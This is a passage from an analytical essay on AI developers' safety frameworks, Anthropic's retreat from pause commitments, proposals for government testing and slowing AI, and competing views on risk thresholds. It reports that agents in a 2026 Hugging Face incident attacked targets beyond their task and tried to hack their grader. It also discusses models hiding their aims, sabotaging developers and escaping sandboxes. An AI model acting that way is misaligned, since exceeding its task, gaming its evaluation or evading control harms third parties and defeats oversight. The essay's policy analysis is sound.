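Only the first two can cause a halt, and both are hard to trigger. Anthropic would need to know a good deal about its competitors' unreleased models, and it admits that it often won't have enough information. The most likely situation seems to be the middle ground, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a halt in that case, but it hasn't promised one.

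### The promise to define level four

Doubts about these commitments began well before the rewrite. In May 2025, on the day Anthropic released Opus 4 with level-three safeguards, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had broken its 2023 promise to define level four by the time it reached level three.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for level four. This was a fair correction, since Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against those thresholds and placed it below them. But the original promise also covered the tests for detecting when a model was nearing level four, which Anthropic had not published in the promised detail. It also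 had not worked out the level-four safeguards.

Anthropic had disclosed the change in the changelog of its March 2025 policy, but Lovely found that the main page listing past versions didn't point it out and that readers had to open a marked-up document to find it. "Quietly" therefore seems fair, but it would be unfair to suggest that Anthropic hid the change.

Lovely asked more broadly how much a commitment means if the company that made it can withdraw it. Anthropic replied that it can't change the policy whenever it likes, because the board has to approve each revision after consulting the Trust. That requirement makes a hasty change less likely, but it gives outsiders no way to stop one. Nine months later, Anthropic used the same process to remove its promise to pause.

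### Was the rewrite an improvement?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a post. Williams and Freund report that he said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. His argument is essentially that a promise nobody can keep doesn't make anyone safer. He stressed how much effort the level-three protections had taken, said SL5 security isn't currently possible, and thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

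Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it after studying it more closely. They think Anthropic had three options, and they prefer the third. It could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and offered something else.

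Anthropic instead offered regular risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company, and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will report whether it meets them. It also kept all its existing protections, so the change weakened only its promises for the future.

They still worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with an unacceptable risk. Anthropic would have caused a scandal by breaking a promise to pause, but it probably won't cause one if it reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies the release. A pause would also have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. This somewhat weakens the collective-action argument, because a pause could change what other developers do.

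Williams and Freund also point out that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could have made more promises that don't depend on anybody else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

On balance their conclusion seems right, but only because the old promise to pause was already weak. If Anthropic would have kept it, the public lost something a risk report can't replace.

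### SaferAI's grades

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 developers for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas. The table shows each developer's overall score and its scores in two of those areas, risk treatment (safeguards) and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

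| Developer | Overall | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% | 7% |

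These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately ambitious, and aviation and nuclear power had decades to reach it. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

The weakest points are the ones that matter most for deciding when to halt. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it will tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Precautions against loss of control were mostly plans for future research. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors', and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

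The grades measure what companies wrote down, which can differ from what they do. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. A company could also score well with a threshold that is far too high. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5% because it considered more than the written framework. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

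Anthropic's grade is for the policy that version 3.0 replaced. Version 3.0 might score lower on safeguards, because Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary language, and higher on reporting.

Developers' frameworks now have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size, and it may encourage vague promises, because a company can't easily violate a commitment that it "may consider" a pause.

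### Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing

In June 2026, a few months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic asked governments for the kind of rules it had said it couldn't impose on itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that publishing safety plans had been enough while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but no longer was once Mythos Preview had made that clear. He wanted governments to regulate advanced models like aircraft, with compulsory testing by a qualified outside party and the power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

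Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a legislative framework. A developer would be covered if it met both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The financial condition exempts small companies. The compute condition will become less reliable as training methods improve, so Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

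Within six months of the law's passage, each covered developer would have to bring in an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the best models and publish its own view of the danger. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones in high-stakes cases.

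Under one of Anthropic's several options for blocking a model, a government agency could act only if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, ban further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. It might have to ask a court for each of these measures. These limits would guard against political abuse, but they would also keep the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, so the system would depend heavily on the evaluators.

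The proposed law would start at a lower level of harm than Anthropic's policy. Its definition of catastrophic risk is in line with California's, and it covers cyberattack, for which Anthropic has no threshold. Amodei reserved the toughest measures for later, when he thought governments might need them, perhaps quite soon, if AI became "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety".

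Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a new one. But the financial condition exempts most new companies, and the rules would also have applied to Anthropic's own releases.

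### What governments have done since

The US government soon blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it used export controls rather than the approach Amodei had in mind. The June letter ordering this gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. A government without a testing law can therefore still stop a release, but the developer may not know in advance what standard it has to meet.

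Otherwise the American approach remains voluntary. An executive order, which Amodei welcomed as a small step, lets companies submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. It gives the government no authority to approve or block the models, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a testing framework in August but still had not published it in September.

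Congress has considered stronger measures. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models. It would not require approval before release or force a company to fix problems found in testing, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In the House, a 269-page bipartisan draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, but in June it had no support from the leaders of either chamber, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

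A Senate draft from September comes closest to Amodei's proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic opposes this unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest in its own proposal.

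At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick with self-regulation. The pledge is morally binding, which was already roughly true of the companies' own frameworks, but independent audits would be a real improvement if they happen.

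The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses.

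## Where the strongest precautions should begin

A regulator that can withdraw a model must decide how dangerous the model has to be before doing so, and a company faces the same decision about its own pauses. The strongest precautions are a halt to release or development, and security that could keep out a leading state's hackers. People disagree about when a developer should take measures that delay its work by months or cost it much of its revenue. Hardly anybody objects to lighter precautions, such as a filter on questions about anthrax.

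### Starting below existential danger

The case for strict intermediate thresholds has three premises:

- A disaster that kills thousands or millions of people is worth preventing even if humanity would recover.
- Strong safeguards take years to build, so a developer that waits for an existential threat won't have them ready.
- Running safeguards at lower levels gives a developer practice and evidence about where they fail.

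Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it released Opus 4 with level-three safeguards. Raman and colleagues are stricter and would set thresholds well before a risk becomes severe. Amodei told CFR that if Anthropic fears what somebody might do with "model six", it hopes to see early signs in "model five".

Even on Parfit's view, which gives far more weight to extinction, a war that kills 99% of people is much worse than peace. Recoverable disasters therefore justify precautions, but only in proportion to the harm. Suppose a one-year halt to AI development delays a medicine that would save 100,000 lives a year. To make up for that loss, the halt would have to prevent about a 10% chance of an attack that kills a million people. A filter would need to prevent much less harm to be justified, because it leaves most of the model's uses intact. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic could remove a model's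 ability to do a very narrow range of dangerous tasks and still have a product to sell.

The point about building time is stronger, but it is a good reason to start security work early and doesn't show that a company should hold back its current model. Suppose, for illustration, that security against state hackers takes three years to build and a new generation of models arrives every six months. The company then has to start six generations before the model that needs the security, or twelve if progress doubles in speed. No test of a current model can show what its twelfth successor will do, so the company has to start on the basis of a forecast.

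### Does practice on misuse carry over to loss of control?

Some precautions against one danger also help against others. The same security measures protect a model's weights whether a thief wants to use the model to build a weapon or as a research assistant. A company that has run biological safeguards for a year also has staff who know how to investigate an alert and decide quickly whether to shut something off.

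A developer can train a model to refuse a terrorist's request for help and have a second model check its answers. But if the model itself is the danger, it may work against these safeguards, and the second model may be no more trustworthy. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that level-three measures were "easier to reason about" because a level-three model isn't autonomous. At level four, a model might be able to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running it, and he thought "none of these precautions are going to make sense". He wanted developers to look inside the model, using methods they kept separate from its training.

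A company can also learn from people's daily attempts to get round its filters and fix the weaknesses they find, but it might have no chance to fix anything after a very capable system escapes.

Smaller failures of control are therefore better practice for preventing larger ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A developer can learn things from that incident that it would never learn by blocking questions about viruses. *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, 2025) suggests that work on today's misaligned models may give clues to more distant existential risks.

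The argument from practice is fairly strong for security and organisation but weak for filters. It also suggests that companies should set early thresholds for loss of control. Anthropic did the opposite in February, when it dropped its threshold for automating junior research.

### The danger of crying wolf

Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 that "it's actually dangerous to cry wolf". If a developer calls a model risky and everyone can see that it's harmless, people may ignore the next warning. Heavy burdens on harmless models would also antagonise people whose support the developer will need later. Amodei therefore favoured if-then commitments, under which a company does little at first but will "clamp down hard when you can show the model is dangerous". He added that the trigger needs a large enough buffer that the company is unlikely to miss the danger.

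He worried about badly aimed laws for the same reason. He expected that if companies had to hire ten lawyers to fill in forms about an obviously safe model, a lasting consensus against regulation would develop within about six months.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he thought a backlash had come by January 2026. He blamed some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024, who he said had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He also said that opportunity, rather than risk, was now driving many political decisions. That change fits his theory, but a new American government and large amounts of commercial money could also explain it.

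Weather forecasting offers some independent evidence that false alarms can do damage. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where more of the previous warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But a tornado warning works only if the public acts on it, whereas a developer can install a filter or improve its security without persuading the public. The crying-wolf argument therefore applies much more to public alarms and broad restrictions than to precautions that most users never notice.

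An early halt could also use up time that would be more useful later. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from such weak models. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. If a country can slow down for only one year before its rivals catch up, and it does so in 2023, it can't do so again in 2027. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position.

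The buffer is the weakest part of the case for waiting, because a company can't measure how much of it is left with benchmarks that every new model passes. Waiting until someone can show the model is dangerous also puts the burden of proof on whoever is worried, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy put it on whoever claimed the model was safe.

In July 2025, Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time. Sixteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A government that had waited because of Brookings' conclusion would have lost more than a year of preparation.

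### No safe last step

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the whole idea of climbing to a dangerous level and stopping there. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

- Developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose exactly what those systems will end up wanting.
- A system far more capable than humanity would use the world's resources for its own aims, and people could not stop it.
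- A method of control has to work the first time anyone tries it on such a system, and success with weaker systems doesn't show that it will.
- Nobody knows how many more improvements it would take to build one.

They conclude that every country should stop now. They propose international monitoring of anyone who holds more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. The eight-chip limit is also a threshold, but it applies to computing power and doesn't require testing a model.

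In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. This position leaves more room for ordinary AI, but it doesn't identify the last model that a company may build before reaching superintelligence.

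A model could also be dangerous before release. One that can sabotage its developer is a threat as soon as staff give it important work, and possibly during training. For this reason, Westover (2026) objects to rules that only block dangerous releases in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He adds that thieves could steal a company's research discoveries even if the company never built a dangerous model. He compares such rules to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may be weaker than expected, even if the driver knows where the edge is.

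The problem is worse if the developer doesn't know where danger begins. Suppose it begins at one of the next ten improvements, each equally likely, and there will be no warning. The next improvement then has a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, the chance for the following one is 1 in 9, and if that one is safe too, the chance rises to 1 in 8. Each safe improvement therefore makes the next one riskier, even though it may make the developer more confident.

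A reliable warning would change this, because the developer could continue until the warning came and then stop. Much of the disagreement is about whether weaker models will provide one. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that clumsy failures can come early, while the damage is still small. It is much weaker evidence about a model that can hide its aims, since the absence of incidents might then mean either that the model is safe or that it is good at hiding. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a race to superintelligence.

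A ban faces serious practical objections. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that it would have to hold for a very long time while many countries and companies had reasons to break it. A ban on anything more powerful than today's models would have a fuzzy boundary, and the clearer alternative, banning all machine learning, would sacrifice an enormous amount. They think people who favour a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for it, so even a ban may depend on smaller disasters happening first.

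A single company could also pause for a limited time. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a leading company that halts its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would lose much less than if it stopped for good. Irving doubts the claim that it's easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. Anthropic's conditional commitments have the same weakness.

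### Amodei's call to slow down

During 2026 the idea of slowing down gained support inside the companies. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development of the most advanced AI. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of ability are developed. The signatories asked Washington to back an international effort but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

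On 12 September, Amodei wrote that the AI industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). In January, he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that later systems could do more.

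The immediate harm he described is around OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" and far below extinction. He had warned against crying wolf, but now he was asking a whole industry to slow down before anyone had shown that a model could end humanity. This doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier view, since he was responding to an incident and a measurable change of pace. But he wasn't prompted by a published threshold. Anthropic didn't announce that it had met its threshold for automated research until two months later.

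His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
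3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment, which means making models reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. He doesn't want to halt training, however.

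Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the AI race. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. A slowdown can protect the leading company. Amodei's plan partly addresses this problem by involving governments and outside evaluators, but Amodei would still have a large influence on the rules.

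In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

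Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, have estimated what such measures would achieve. The table combines estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). All the estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks later | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
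| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on the compute used for capability research | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

Only the cap on compute comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares frontier AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 km/h after the 14-day offer. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

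Lifland is a little less critical and sees value in practising the technique, but he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China, and to resume slowly if China refuses. Lifland and colleagues also argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer ideas to steal. Their argument weakens Amodei's point about authoritarian states, though probably not enough to support a slowdown lasting many years without an agreement.

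### Existential risk that builds up

All of these positions place existential danger at the top of a scale. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In the familiar kind of risk, which she calls "decisive", a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" kind, many lesser harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption, together wear down institutions and trust. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

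The main concern here is how the harms interact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five kinds of strain and each has a 10% chance of being severe in a given decade. If they're independent, the chance that all five are severe is 1 in 100,000. If one severe strain gives the next a 50% chance of becoming severe, and so on down the line, the chance that the first becomes severe and sets off all the others is 1 in 160. In the second case, a company that studied each strain separately would miss most of the risk of all five becoming severe.

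Current thresholds are badly suited to this kind of risk. California's threshold covers only harm from a single incident, and capability thresholds usually apply to one model at a time, so ten models could each stay below every threshold and still do serious damage together.

But slow damage gives people time to notice and respond, and societies have recovered from long periods of corruption, repression and economic decline. For Kasirzadeh's argument to hold, AI would have to make recovery impossible. Permanent surveillance might do that, if it stopped people from organising against a bad government. Her account also implies that almost any harm could contribute to extinction or collapse, which does little to help a developer decide which model to hold back. Her argument is a better reason for governments to track combined effects across society than for a company to add another threshold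 to its policy.

### Resilience instead of limits on capability

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to relying mainly on controls on AI models to prevent harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also think that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, since everyone would depend on those few.

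They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. A request for a polite email to an employee often doesn't show whether the sender is a colleague or a fraudster. But an email provider can check the sender and the links, and its defences work whichever model wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks and being able to make vaccines quickly.

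This approach has a large advantage over thresholds because it still works after someone releases a dangerous model for anyone to download. It also helps against natural pandemics and human hackers, so the money isn't wasted if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

Resilience can be too slow. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. An attacker with a new pathogen could do enormous damage in that time. Resilience also does little against an AI system that people can't switch off.

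Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mostly about how fast the rest of society adopts AI, so METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't refute it. The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with their claim, because the agents did their damage from inside an AI company and slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection.

The two approaches can also support each other. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Mythos Preview to allow time to build resilience. Leicht would apply the same idea to the whole industry, letting AI advance faster when security and resilience are good and slowing it when they aren't. That seems more sensible than choosing one approach, but it would require measuring resilience, for which there are even fewer agreed tests than for models.

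### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics think concern about existential risk is itself harmful. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, a company that justifies its precautions by the threat of extinction could make the public care less about discrimination, fraud or lost jobs.

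Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants altogether. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, and nobody took part more than once.

One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. Later versions of the experiment also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

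The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, first experiment (1–5) | +0.18 | 0.00 |
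| The same, third experiment (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their impact, second experiment (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same, third experiment (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood, second experiment (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same, third experiment (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that clearly supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whatever they had read, and rated the two similarly for impact.

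This is fairly good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget present harms, but it doesn't show what years of such headlines would do. It also doesn't settle the critics' concern about money and political attention, because a minister with a fixed budget has to choose between priorities and a survey participant doesn't. The experiments didn't test Amodei's worry about crying wolf either, since no participant saw a warning turn out to be false.

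Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a government may win more public support for strict rules by justifying them with harms below the existential level.

### What each position means for a current model

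Anthropic places several of its current models above its lower biological threshold and below its upper one. The positions imply quite different treatment of such a model. Some of the entries are inferences, because not everyone who holds these positions has discussed this exact case.

| Position | What it would require for this model |
|---|---|
| Start below existential danger | Biological filters and protection against theft before release; work now on the stronger security that the upper threshold will need |
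| Reserve the strongest measures for higher levels | The same narrow filters and basic security; no halt, but regular tests with a buffer below the upper threshold |
| Slow down, as Amodei proposes | The same safeguards, plus outside evaluators inside the company and a waiting period before the model helps to improve its successors |
| Pause AI research and negotiate, as Lifland proposes | A pause in work on more capable successors, whatever the biological tests show |
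| Stop altogether, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose | An international ban on building anything more capable, with monitoring of advanced chips |
| Prohibit superintelligence, as the October 2025 statement proposes | Nothing specific to this model; a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement and public support |
| Watch for accumulating harm, following Kasirzadeh | Monitoring of the model's effects on society together with those of other models, including harms too small to cross any threshold |
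| Build resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose | DNA screening, outbreak detection and faster vaccine production, with less reliance on the model's own filters |
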